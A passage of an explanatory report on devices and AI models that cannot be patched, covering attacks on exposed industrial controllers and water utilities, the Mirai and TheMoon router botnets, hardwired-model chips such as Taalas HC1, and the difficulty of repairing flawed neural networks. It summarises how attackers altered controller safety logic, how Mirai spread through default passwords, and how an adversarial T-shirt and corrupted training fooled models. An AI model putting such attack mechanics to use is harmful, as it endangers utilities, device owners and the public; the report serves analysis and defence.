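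A larger campaign began by March 2026. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other agencies, describes attacks on controllers from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens, including the S7-1200. The attackers used the makers' own programming software to connect to badly configured controllers that were exposed to the internet. They copied project files, changed or deleted parts of the programs, and altered the data on operators' screens. At one site, they loaded a project that kept most of the original program but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. A few organisations suffered disruption and financial losses.

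The agencies name no specific flaw in this campaign. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) cites outside research linking the campaign to the Rockwell key flaw, and Rockwell has confirmed that attackers exploited the flaw. But the flaw cannot explain the whole campaign, because the Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers do not have it, and one of the targeted Rockwell models, the Micro850, is not on the company's list of affected products. The flaw lets other programs pose as Rockwell's software, but these attackers already had the real software, which may have been all they needed on a controller with no access restrictions.

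Rockwell's switch would have blocked remote changes to the program. The FBI and its partners advise owners to inspect the project before they turn the switch, because doing so also locks in whatever an attacker has already loaded.

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in more than 30 communities in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, they shut down the well and the treatment plant for around two hours. In Clayton County, Georgia, the water authority advised its 300,000 customers to boil their water because of a drop in pressure. Tenable reports that the attacks reached at least 12 states and that officials had not publicly blamed any group by 10 August.

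The FBI identified the targets as Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers, which are also missing from the list for the key flaw. The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out. CISA linked this kind of activity to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted in July. Attackers most often got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

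These cases suggest that better patching would have prevented few of the recent attacks. Taking the controllers off the internet would have stopped most of them. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), produced with Siemens, also found that CyberAv3ngers relies on internet-facing controllers. It describes the group's progress from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls.

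Attackers do sometimes use published flaws in industrial equipment, as they did with the Rockwell key and, earlier, with a flaw in Siemens's SIPROTEC relays, which protect electrical substations from faults. In July 2015 Siemens reported that a network message could disable the relays. The details became public in May 2016 at a conference in Moscow, where a 17-year-old used the flaw against a model substation in a contest. Seven months later, in December, attackers included it in Industroyer, malicious software aimed at electricity networks. By 2018 it was part of Metasploit, a widely available hacking toolkit. Wetzels and Hassanien use this history to argue that the likelihood of an attack can change quickly after years of little interest.

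AI may speed up that change. In August 2026 the NSA (2026) warned that attackers were studying Siemens controllers in the United States and developing ways to attack them with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The accompanying FBI (2026) advisory lists the S7-1200 and S7-1500 among the targets, along with the older S7-200, S7-300 and S7-400. The attackers were generating the scripts from publicly available information. If this works, many more people could exploit a flaw that once required a specialist in one company's products, even though the controllers themselves would be unchanged.

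### Are the plants isolated, and do most flaws matter?

Many owners regard old flaws as a minor problem because their controllers sit on isolated networks and attackers never use most published flaws. Isolation does keep many controllers out of reach, but many others are exposed. Censys (2026), which scans the internet, could see 4,117 Siemens S7-1200 controllers and 4,148 Rockwell devices on 30 July 2026, and had counted 5,219 Rockwell devices in April. If the two Rockwell counts are comparable, the number of visible devices fell by about a fifth in under four months, which is fast by the standards of industrial patching.

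Owners may also wrongly believe that their controllers are isolated from the internet. Censys notes that routine scans often miss cellular modems, which a contractor may have installed so that nobody had to drive to a remote pump. In Plymouth, Minnesota, the city had to disconnect cellular equipment at two water towers and several wastewater stations to stop the July attack.

The argument about unused flaws is stronger. If a controller already accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, fixing a bug in its login page changes little. Wetzels and Hassanien give the example of a substation device that opens and closes circuit breakers on unauthenticated commands. A second flaw that also lets an attacker open the breakers is almost irrelevant. A flaw that lets the attacker destroy the device's firmware is more serious, because staff can close a breaker again from the control room but would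 have to visit the substation to deal with a ruined device, and perhaps replace it. Wetzels and Hassanien therefore advise experienced owners to patch the flaws that would add the worst new consequences and accept that many others can wait.

Waiting is reasonable for an owner who can install a patch if the threat grows. In 2024, the owner of a Rockwell controller could point out that the key flaw was three years old and that nobody had reported an attack. By 2026 the threat had grown, and there was still no patch. A low likelihood of attack is a good reason to delay a patch, but a much weaker reason to rely on equipment that can never be patched.

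## Who pays when consumer devices are abandoned?

A household that keeps an old router may bear very little of the risk, unlike a waterworks that keeps an old controller, which bears much of it. Criminals can use the router to attack a company on another continent while the family's own connection keeps working. The maker was paid for the router years ago. Most of the harm therefore falls on strangers, though owners sometimes have to replace the device or come under suspicion for a crime that someone else committed through it.

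### Why support ends while the device still works

A company that sells cheap routers earns money from each one only once, but researchers and attackers keep finding flaws as long as people use them. Suppose the company makes a $5 profit on each of 100,000 routers, or $500,000 in all. If a patch in the sixth year costs $100,000 to write, test and distribute, it takes a fifth of that profit and brings in no new sales. The company would earn more by spending the money on its next model. An internet provider that supplies routers to its customers has a stronger reason to patch them, because those customers pay every month and may leave if the connection fails.

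Some makers could not repair their old routers even if they wanted to. In *APT in a World of Rising Interdependence*, the security specialist Dan Geer (2014) described the software in home routers as a snapshot of Linux and of the cheapest chips available when the router was designed. He asserted that the only three companies making the chips, all of them large, could no longer rebuild the software they had shipped from its source code. He based this on long engineering experience and not on a test, but it fits Schneier's account of the router trade from the same year. The software was also out of date when the router went on sale, so part of its useful life was already over. Both accounts are more than a decade old, and some makers may have improved since.

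Owners have little incentive to replace a router that works. Geer observed that most computers had become good enough for what people did with them, so new software no longer gave people a reason to buy new hardware. A router from 2012 may still be fast enough for a small household, and it usually has no screen to show that its updates have stopped.

### What buyers can find out

Buyers might pay extra for ten years of updates if they could tell which products came with them. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), US Federal Trade Commission staff tested whether buyers could tell by looking up 184 connected products in 64 categories, including routers, security cameras, hearing aids and children's toothbrushes. They spent up to three minutes on the maker's page for each product and up to three more on a Google search.

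Of the 184 product pages, 163 (88.6%) did not state how long support would last or when it would end. The Google search failed for 124 products (67.4%). A buyer who tried both methods would have found some information for 64 products and none for the other 120, about two thirds of the total.

Some of the information that staff found was misleading. Two makers promised "lifetime" support on the product page, but one gave an end date of 2028 elsewhere on its website, and the other had stopped security updates in 2021. For another product, Google's AI-generated summary listed three to six months of updates, but that figure was the battery life. In 30 cases, the maker had published the information on its website but not on the page where a shopper would look first.

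The staff drew many of the products from lists of recommended ones, so the sample was not random, and obscure brands may well do worse. A longer search through manuals and warranties would probably have found more end dates. A maker that publishes no end date may also support its products for years. But the study measures what an ordinary shopper can learn, and that affects competition. A company that pays for long support cannot easily charge for it if shoppers can't tell its router from one that its maker will abandon next year.

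The FTC staff argued that failing to disclose the support period may already break US law on warranties and deceptive practices. Some newer laws, covered in a later section, go further and set minimum support periods. Disclosure alone would not solve the whole problem, because even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay more for a router in order to protect a stranger's website.

### Mirai, from infection to attack

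A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that carry out an attacker's commands. The best-documented botnet of consumer devices is Mirai. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, follows it over seven months. Mirai began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from a single address at a US hosting company. About 40 minutes after the scan ended, the first hijacked devices started scanning too.

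Each device infected with Mirai scanned random internet addresses for devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults for particular cameras, video recorders and routers. If a pair worked, the infected device sent it to the attackers' server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of processor and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file to avoid detection, shut down rival malware and began scanning for more victims while it waited for commands. Restarting the device removed Mirai, but Mirai could infect it again if the password stayed the same.

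Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. By September it had settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. On September 21, its operators launched a distributed denial-of-service attack on Krebs on Security, a website about computer crime. In this kind of attack, many devices send so much traffic to one target that real visitors cannot get through. The traffic reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average for attacks on that site. If 250,000 devices took part, each sent about 2.5 megabits per second, roughly as much as a video call, so few owners would have noticed.

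A month later Mirai hit Dyn, a company that translates website names into the numeric addresses computers use. People had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, which relied on Dyn. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation and disrupted the other sites incidentally.

The owners of the devices and the victims of the attacks were mostly in different countries. Half of the infected devices were in South America and Southeast Asia, and half of the targets were in the United States. Brazil had more infected devices than any other country, so a rule requiring Brazilians to secure their cameras would largely have protected companies abroad.

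Internet providers may have paid for some of the clean-up. By late February 2017, the Mirai botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had once had the most, fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues take such sharp drops as a sign that certain providers acted against Mirai.

Mirai spread through default passwords, which also work on devices that their makers still support, so it shows how insecure devices harm strangers more than it shows the effects of abandonment. Antonakakis and colleagues did warn that hundreds of thousands of devices could lose support while still in use, and that the danger to other internet users would grow until someone disconnected the devices.

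### Old routers for rent

Attackers can get into some unsupported routers without a password. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warned about TheMoon, malware that enters a router through a flaw and can then use it to look for others. Geer had mentioned TheMoon in March 2014, when it was spreading through Linksys routers. Eleven years later, new variants were still infecting old routers. A related FBI warning named thirteen vulnerable models, most of them Linksys products, according to Cyber Security News.

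TheMoon lets criminals turn a router into a proxy, which relays their traffic so that it seems to come from the owner's home. Other people will pay to use these proxies. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted*, prosecutors alleged that four men had infected older routers and sold access to them through two websites, Anyproxy and 5socks. Customers paid between $9.95 and $110 a month. The 5socks site advertised more than 7,000 proxies, and investigators believe the men took in over $46 million. These are allegations, but they suggest why criminals want routers that no longer earn their makers anything.

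The people who lose money may never have owned such a router. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes how a criminal with a stolen bank password can log in through a proxy in the victim's city, which makes the bank less likely to notice anything odd. The router's owner may appear responsible. Attackers also use hijacked old routers to launch coordinated attacks, according to *Cyber Criminal Services Target End-of-Life Routers to Launch Attacks* (2025), a WaterISAC notice for water utilities.

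The FBI advises owners to replace a router once support ends. That fixes the problem, but the owner pays for a new device largely to protect other people. Owners can reduce the risk for free by turning off remote administration, the feature that lets someone change the router's settings over the internet. The FBI reported that old routers infected by a recent variant of TheMoon malware had this feature turned on.

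Governments exploit neglected routers as well. In April 2026 the FBI described how Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of vulnerable routers around the world, including some made by TP-Link. Laptops and phones picked up the new settings when they connected, which let the attackers direct users of certain services to false addresses and collect their passwords. Vargas (2026) reported in *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers* that Russian hackers have also used such routers to get into critical infrastructure, and that in July agencies in several countries urged organisations to replace outdated equipment.

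### Streaming boxes that arrive infected

Some cheap streaming boxes end up in the same proxy trade even though no one has abandoned them. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) describes BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of streaming boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and similar products. Criminals either installed malicious software before the device was sold or hid it in apps that the device had to download, usually during set-up. Researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also found infected boxes and warned that unsuspecting buyers could get into trouble with the authorities.

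A longer support period would do little to help these buyers. The malware may survive a factory reset, and buyers have little reason to trust updates from a company that sold infected boxes, knowingly or not. The FBI suggests disconnecting suspicious devices, which leaves the buyer to bear the loss.

Botnets of consumer devices now launch far larger attacks than Mirai did. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mostly products such as video recorders, webcams and routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). That is nearly 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs on Security. Some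 victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, and in some cases the attackers also demanded payment. Krebs on Security (2026) judged the botnets capable of knocking almost any target offline. The Justice Department did not say how many of the devices had lost support, so these figures measure the harm from insecure consumer devices in general.

### One attack for millions of identical devices

A single hijacked camera can do little damage, but Geer argued that cheap devices become dangerous to society in very large numbers, especially when they are all alike. Security specialists call a large population of identical systems a monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with one crop, where a single disease can kill every plant. A later section discusses whether identical copies of an AI model carry a similar risk.

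Identical devices attract attackers, who can develop an attack once and use it on all of them. Geer cited the security researcher Dave Aitel, who holds that the hardest part of making an attack is testing it. If every router is the same, a test on one is enough. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and each hijacked router brings in $10 a month. A hundred routers would not be worth attacking, but 10,000 identical ones would repay the cost in about two weeks.

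In Geer's worst case, an attacker hijacks most home routers and then orders them to flood the network and erase their own firmware. Owners would have to throw them away and buy new ones, which would probably have the same kinds of flaws.

Geer argued that the danger was already serious, citing simulations by Sean Gorman in which networks became much more prone to cascading failure once 43% of the machines shared an exploitable flaw. He concluded that home routers had passed this level because only three companies made their chips. This does not follow, since three equal competitors would each have a third of the market. But attackers can do serious harm with a much smaller share. At its peak of 600,000 devices, Mirai had only about one device for every 7,000 addresses in the range it scanned.

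Mirai also fits the argument poorly, because it infected many different products from dozens of makers that shared guessable passwords rather than a design. Variety gives little protection if every maker repeats the same mistake, and it makes repair harder. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore welcomed a move towards fewer operating systems, which would let specialists solve a security problem once for many products.

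Geer himself accepted the main argument for uniformity, that nobody could manage so many machines centrally if they were all different. A company with one design can write one repair and send it to every customer. Deutsche Telekom, the German internet provider, did so in late 2016, after a new variant of Mirai began attacking home routers through a flaw in the system that providers use to manage them remotely. The variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom and helped push the botnet to its peak. But the company could update its routers automatically, so it patched them quickly with little effort from customers. By 10 December, infections had dropped back on the European networks that the variant had hit hardest.

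This defence depends on someone who still has the source code, the signing key and a reason to spend money. Deutsche Telekom had a reason because its customers were still paying it every month. When a maker ends support, central repair stops, but an attack that works on one router still works on all the others. Each owner would have to act separately, and most do not know that anything is wrong. Geer proposed that devices nobody can reach should be built to stop working after a fixed time, which a later section examines.

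The police cannot easily take over the maker's job of repairing flaws. In the Anyproxy case, the FBI seized the domain names and foreign police disabled the botnet, which cut the operators off from the routers they had hijacked. But these actions could not repair the flaws in those routers, so another group could hijack any that remained in use.

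## Which AI models are fielded with no way to correct them?

Many AI models on consumer devices are easier to correct than an abandoned router. Apple and Google replace the language models on their newer phones through software updates, and Tesla sends new driver-assistance networks to its cars over the owner's Wi-Fi. Engineers call a model that runs on the device where people use it an edge AI model. The term is unrelated to "edge device" in network security, which means a router or firewall. A phone stores its model as a file in rewritable memory and has room for a new version before it deletes the old one. It also has a fast connection and a battery that its owner charges every night. The maker has a reason to provide updates because it hopes to sell the owner another phone.

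A model becomes hard to correct when some of these conditions are missing. The table lists five ways this can happen, starting with the models that are hardest to correct. A single product can face several of these problems.

| Where the model is | What blocks new weights | What a correction takes |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a chip's wiring | The factory fixed the weights in metal | A new chip for every device |
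| In a microcontroller's firmware | Too little memory, power or radio capacity | A slow transfer that the designer planned for, or a visit to the device |
| On a machine cut off from its maker | No usable connection | Waiting for the machine to return, or carrying the update to it |
| In a product approved in one version | No permission to use a different version | Approval of the new version |
| In a copy that somebody downloaded | The developer has no access to the copy | A decision by whoever holds the copy |

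### How a chip can contain a model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, an ordinary processor has to fetch the model's weights again from separate memory chips. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) calculates the energy this takes for a model with seven billion 16-bit weights. Those weights take up 14 gigabytes, and moving one bit uses about 20 trillionths of a joule, so fetching them uses 2.24 joules per token, before any arithmetic. At ten tokens a second, the memory traffic alone would draw 22 watts, several times what a phone can sustain. Storing each weight in 4 bits would cut this to a quarter, which is still a lot for a small battery.

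A hardwired model avoids this traffic because the factory builds the weights into the chip's wiring. A general-purpose multiplier needs about 250 logic gates, the basic parts of a digital circuit, because it has to work for any weight. Li's circuit for a weight of 0.375 needs only one adder, with 16 gates, because 0.375 is a quarter plus an eighth, and a chip can divide a binary number by 4 or 8 by connecting its wires two or three places along. Weights close to zero need no circuit, and Li expects to leave out 15% to 25% of the model's weights for this reason. The circuit for 0.375 is small because it can multiply only by that number, which also means nobody can correct the weight once the chip is made.

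*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that stores a model's weights in the routes its wires take, so changing a weight would mean moving a wire. The design is for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, each of which has one of 16 possible values. Every artificial neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each value. Each input travels along a wire to the region that matches its weight, which adds up all the inputs it receives and then multiplies the total by that value.

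Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made a chip, HC1, with Llama 3.1 8B hardwired into it. Meta released this language model, which has eight billion weights, in 2024. The weights are stored in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it prints the chip's layers. Taalas keeps the details secret, but its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that a single transistor can store a weight and multiply by it. Rewritable memory next to the mask ROM holds the current conversation and any adapters, which are small sets of extra trained numbers that change the behaviour of a frozen model. The next section discusses how well adapters can repair such a model.

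Taalas puts a different model on the chip by changing two of the chip's metal layers and keeping the rest of the design. The company says it can turn a new model into working hardware in two months. This is quick compared with patches for industrial controllers, but the process produces only new chips, and somebody still has to remove the old ones.

Replacing an HC1 chip is not difficult so far, because Taalas launched it as a chatbot demonstration and an online service, so the chips stayed in servers where a technician could swap a card. AMD (2026), a large chip company, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the technology with its own data-centre processors. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. These plans concern data centres,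 where the owner of a hardwired model can replace it. The model would be much harder to reach if the same kind of chip were built into a product that customers took away.

### Which results come from real chips?

Taalas measured the speed of HC1 itself. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the best alternatives. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes a test of the public demonstration, whose counter showed 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second on typical questions. When asked for a 100-page book, the demonstration produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

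HC1 is also less accurate than the original Llama model because Taalas stored the weights in only 3 or 6 bits each, which Bajic acknowledges lowers the quality of the answers. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) estimates that HC1 is about 14.6% worse on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and that it answers about as well as a model with 1.7 billion weights. The estimate is indirect. It is based on how often the public service's choice of words differed from the original Llama's when continuing the openings of documents. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also work for Exstill, which is designing a rival chip. Taalas plans to use a more precise number format in its next generation, but chips it has already made will keep the old one.

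Li calculated an energy saving of about 50 times for each operation, but only 10 to 15 times for a complete system, because an ordinary processor still has to do part of the work. That processor would also limit a laptop to between 10 and 20 tokens a second. Li also built two test circuits on a reprogrammable chip. In one, a single artificial neuron with fixed weights needed 45% less logic than a general-purpose version. In the other, a small but complete network with fixed weights needed more than three times the logic available on the chip, while a conventional version of the same network used 21%.

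Li concludes from the failed fit that hardwired models need custom-made chips. The result also shows that a hardwired chip grows with the size of the model, because it needs a separate circuit for each weight, while a conventional chip can use the same multiplier for many weights in turn. Li has not yet tested how well a full hardwired model would answer questions.

Liu and colleagues have a detailed layout for their chips but have not manufactured them. In simulation, a set of 16 produces about 250,000 tokens a second in total. Factories print each layer of a chip through a stencil called a photomask, and a straightforward hardwired version of GPT-oss 120B would need $6 billion worth of photomasks. Liu and colleagues confine the weights to a few upper layers so that all 16 chips can share most of their photomasks. They estimate that this reduces the one-off cost to $184 million for the first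 set and $44.3 million for a later set with new weights.

Under the assumed schedule, the owner would replace the weights once a year, at $44.3 million each time. If somebody found a serious flaw two months after a replacement, the owner would have to pay for the next one early or keep using the flawed model for ten months. Factories face a similar choice when a patch arrives between maintenance shutdowns.

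### Hardwired models for medicine, cars and phones

Li says that nobody can update the chip without replacing it, and considers it unsuitable for research models that change every month or for products that adapt to each user. Li nevertheless recommends it for cars, robots and other embedded systems. Li also suggests it for "stable" products that get a new model every one or two years, such as medical diagnosis.

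This recommendation treats updates as planned improvements. The two-year cycle is based on when the maker expects to have a better model, but a dangerous error in reading scans could be discovered in the third month. A medical device that lasted 9.5 years, like the typical pacemaker described earlier, would need four replacement chips on that cycle. Li estimates that a chip for a model with seven billion weights would cost about $190 if a factory made 100,000 of them. Each round of replacements for 100,000 devices would cost about $19 million, excluding the cost of opening the devices and fitting the chips.

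Li accepts that even a cycle of one to two years may be too slow, since Meta released Llama 3.1 three months after Llama 3. Li proposes choosing a model version meant for long-term support, as makers of embedded devices do with Linux. But a long-term version of Linux is safe to keep for years because its maintainers continue to release fixes, and a hardwired chip could not install fixes to its model.

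Other researchers are designing read-only chips for use outside data centres. *ROMA* (2025) describes one for vehicles, robots and phones, which would put permanent weights into some of the products that now have the best update paths. *BitROM* (2025) describes a chip that fits two weights into each transistor by using a model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and *TOM* (2026) describes another chip for such weights. All three designs support adapters, so a maker could still change some of the model's behaviour after the sale.

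Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, propose going further and building the network out of a physical material. One of their examples is a block of glass whose fine internal structure alters light passing through it, so that the light carries out the calculation. They suggest makers could release new hardware about once a year, and they expect most uses to need some programmable electronics around the fixed part. They support the idea with rough calculations but have not built such a device.

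In an ordinary updatable device, usually only a little start-up code is permanent. In a hardwired model, the permanent part determines most of what the model does, and only a small adapter can be rewritten.

### Fixed circuits with replaceable weights

A chip can save much of this energy without making the weights permanent. In the Exstill design, Manohararajah and Thangarasa make only the model's architecture permanent (the arrangement of its layers and the calculations they perform). The weights stay in rewritable memory on the same chip as the arithmetic, so they do not travel far. A company could correct the model by training new weights and loading them.

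Exstill's chip exists only as a design. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than an Nvidia B300, a leading data-centre processor, when each serves twelve users with a model of similar quality. They measured the B300 and simulated their own chip. They estimate that better software on the B300 would roughly halve the advantage.

They also estimate that their chip uses 1.8 times the theoretical minimum, which is the energy needed for the model's arithmetic alone. Permanent weights could save some of the energy above that minimum, and circuits like Li's could reduce the energy the arithmetic needs. But if the estimate is right, a designer could get most of the improvement over today's processors and still be able to replace the weights.

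The better argument for permanent weights is that they take up less space. HC1 holds eight billion weights on 815 square millimetres of silicon, while the Exstill design holds 1.7 billion on 526. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Exstill chip also has room for twelve long conversations. If HC1 answers only about as well as a model with 1.7 billion weights, its extra weights have brought little benefit so far.

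Replaceable weights allow only some corrections, because the new model must have the same architecture as the old one. Li also sketches a compromise that would make 60% to 70% of the weights permanent and keep the rest in rewritable memory. The rewritable weights would be those in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. Li expects this version to keep 70% to 80% of the energy saving. It is unknown how many flaws a maker could correct by changing only those weights.

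### Models in tiny devices

A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, found in devices such as thermostats and industrial sensors. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in use at about 250 billion. Engineers can shrink a neural network to fit on a microcontroller by removing weights that have little effect, storing the others less precisely, or training a small network to imitate a large one. The resulting network may take up only a few hundred kilobytes and still recognise a spoken command or detect an unusual vibration in a motor. Developers often build the weights into the firmware, so changing the model means updating the firmware.

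The memory is usually rewritable but small. If a sensor has 512 kilobytes of storage and its model takes up 300, a new model of similar size has to overwrite the old one. An update that fails halfway then leaves the sensor with no working model.

The radio may be a tighter limit. If the sensor receives 1,000 bits a second, a 300-kilobyte model takes 40 minutes to arrive. On a shared frequency where the sender may transmit only 1% of the time, the transfer takes almost three days. Receiving and storing the data also drains a battery that may have been meant to last for years. Some sensors have no battery and run on energy from their surroundings, such as light, so they can lose power at any point in the update.

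Engineers can deal with these problems if they plan for them. Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss saving the sensor's progress so it can resume an interrupted update, and using a bootloader that can recover from a failed one. These measures use some of the same scarce memory and energy, so a maker that wants the cheapest possible sensor has a reason to leave them out.

The survey by Raghuwanshi and colleagues gives about 2 billion installations of such small models in 2022 and a projected 11 billion in 2027. These figures don't show how many of the devices can accept a new model. A wireless earbud can get one from its paired phone, but a vibration sensor inside a ventilation shaft may keep its first model for as long as it is in use.

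### Machines out of contact

A machine may have enough memory and power for an update but no way to receive it. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so some makers have added a model that recognises a target in the camera image and keeps steering the drone towards it after the link fails. Soldiers can load new weights before take-off, but once the link fails, nobody can correct the model or call off the attack.

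If a drone flies for half an hour and comes back, its model can't be updated only during that half hour. But any harm will probably happen during the flight, so a later correction helps only later missions. If drones spend years in storage before their only flight, someone has to find and update each one before it goes out, or soldiers will use whatever version the factory installed.

Operators deliberately limit communication with other machines. A ship that transmits can give away its position, so its crew may be able to receive an update but not send confirmation that it worked. The operator of a power plant may keep a monitoring model on an isolated network so that attackers cannot reach it. A technician can still bring new weights on a USB stick, as with the offline pump controller. But an isolated machine sends no records of its mistakes to the developer, who may not learn that the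 model needs correcting.

It is unknown how many machines carry such models, because armed forces rarely publish their numbers and plant operators have little reason to. Jamming gives drone makers a strong incentive to put such models in more drones.

### Models frozen by approval

A model that reads scans on a hospital workstation can stay frozen because the regulator approved the product with one exact set of weights, even if the workstation has plenty of memory and a fast connection and the maker has a better version ready. Hospitals could not use the new version until the regulator had agreed. Abbott faced the same kind of delay with its defibrillator software. The rules differ between countries and kinds of change, and a later section covers them.

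Lifting this kind of freeze takes time and paperwork but no new hardware. The freeze may become permanent if too few customers remain to justify the cost of a new approval, as with the forty old pump controllers.

The freeze also protects patients. When a model changes only after a review, doctors can expect the version they use to behave like the tested version. New weights could improve the average result but make the model worse for some patients, such as those scanned on an older machine.

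The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled medical devices records products, not units in use, so it cannot show how many hospitals depend on an older version of a model that its maker has since improved.

### Copies that the developer cannot recall

The developer of an open-weight model lets other people download its weights. Bajic explains that Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B for its first chip, the HC1, partly because the model was openly available. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, a compressed copy also runs, though very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. Meta, which developed the model, cannot replace the weights on either device. The owner of the Raspberry Pi can replace them in minutes, while the owner of an HC1 would need a new chip.

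If the developer of an open-weight model finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. The developer usually has no complete list of users and no way to install the correction for them. It can remove the original from its website, but copies remain on other people's computers and may still be available to download elsewhere.

Many of these copies differ from the original because people have compressed them to fit smaller computers or trained them further for particular tasks. Manohararajah and Thangarasa used 35 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B in their test of HC1. If the original were corrected, somebody would have to compress it again for each type of computer, and everyone who had trained the old version for a task would have to repeat that training on the new one.

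Download figures are a poor measure of how many copies of a model are in use. A company may download a model once and run it on thousands of servers, and a hobbyist may download ten models and soon delete them.

A person with a downloaded model is in some ways better placed to correct it than the owner of an abandoned router is to fix the router. The router's owner usually lacks the source code and the signing key, but anyone who has a model's weights can change them without the developer's permission. A company that builds an open-weight model into its product can correct every unit through its own update path, even if the model's developer has shut down.

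People who download a model can also refuse a correction or undo it. Few router owners want to keep a flaw, since it does nothing for them. But if a model's flaw is that it helps people commit fraud, fraudsters who downloaded it have good reason to keep the old version.

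## Can a flaw in a neural network be patched?

A developer can often change how a neural network behaves, sometimes with a file no bigger than a photograph. Removing one fault without affecting anything else is much harder, because nobody can identify the part of the network that causes it.

### A faulty line and a faulty model

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) traces it to an error in a single line of code, which let attackers send the server more data than it had set aside memory for. An engineer who finds such a line can rewrite it, read the surrounding program to see what depends on it, and repeat the attack to check that it fails.

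A neural network can fail even when no line of its code is faulty. Researchers once designed a T-shirt pattern that kept two popular image-recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. Spring and colleagues used the shirt to examine how a security team would handle a flaw in a trained model. The failure comes from millions of weights acting together, and the same weights let the models detect people in ordinary clothes. Spring and colleagues acknowledged that researchers did not know which lines of code to change or which other algorithm to use. They could only suggest workarounds, such as enforcing a dress code or switching to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images. Infrared would help because a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed one.

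### Reports that lead to no repair

A flaw reported in ordinary software usually gets a catalogue number, a severity score, and then a patch from the maker. Spring and colleagues tried to apply this process to a weakness CERT/CC had warned about, which lets attackers fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The weakness scored 10, the maximum, on the usual severity scale, but Spring and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no maker to notify, and the only known remedy was to surround the model with other protections.

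Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported similar doubts from a workshop of security and AI specialists. Patching a model may require expensive retraining or make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it may not be feasible at all. A repair may not carry over to copies that customers have adapted. People can also disagree about whether there is a flaw, for example when sunglasses defeat a face-recognition system. Musser and colleagues therefore expected companies to keep flawed models in service and rely on mitigations.

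Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after an attack corrupted what it learned, but Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that a company may be unable to suspend a model on a customer's device. They also did not know how a maker could show that a patched model worked as well as the old one and no longer had the flaw.

The usual process for patching software has sometimes worked for neural networks. A flaw in Apple's Face ID was given a vulnerability catalogue number in 2019, and Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models. Apple controlled both the models and the update path, and it did not need to explain which weights were at fault.

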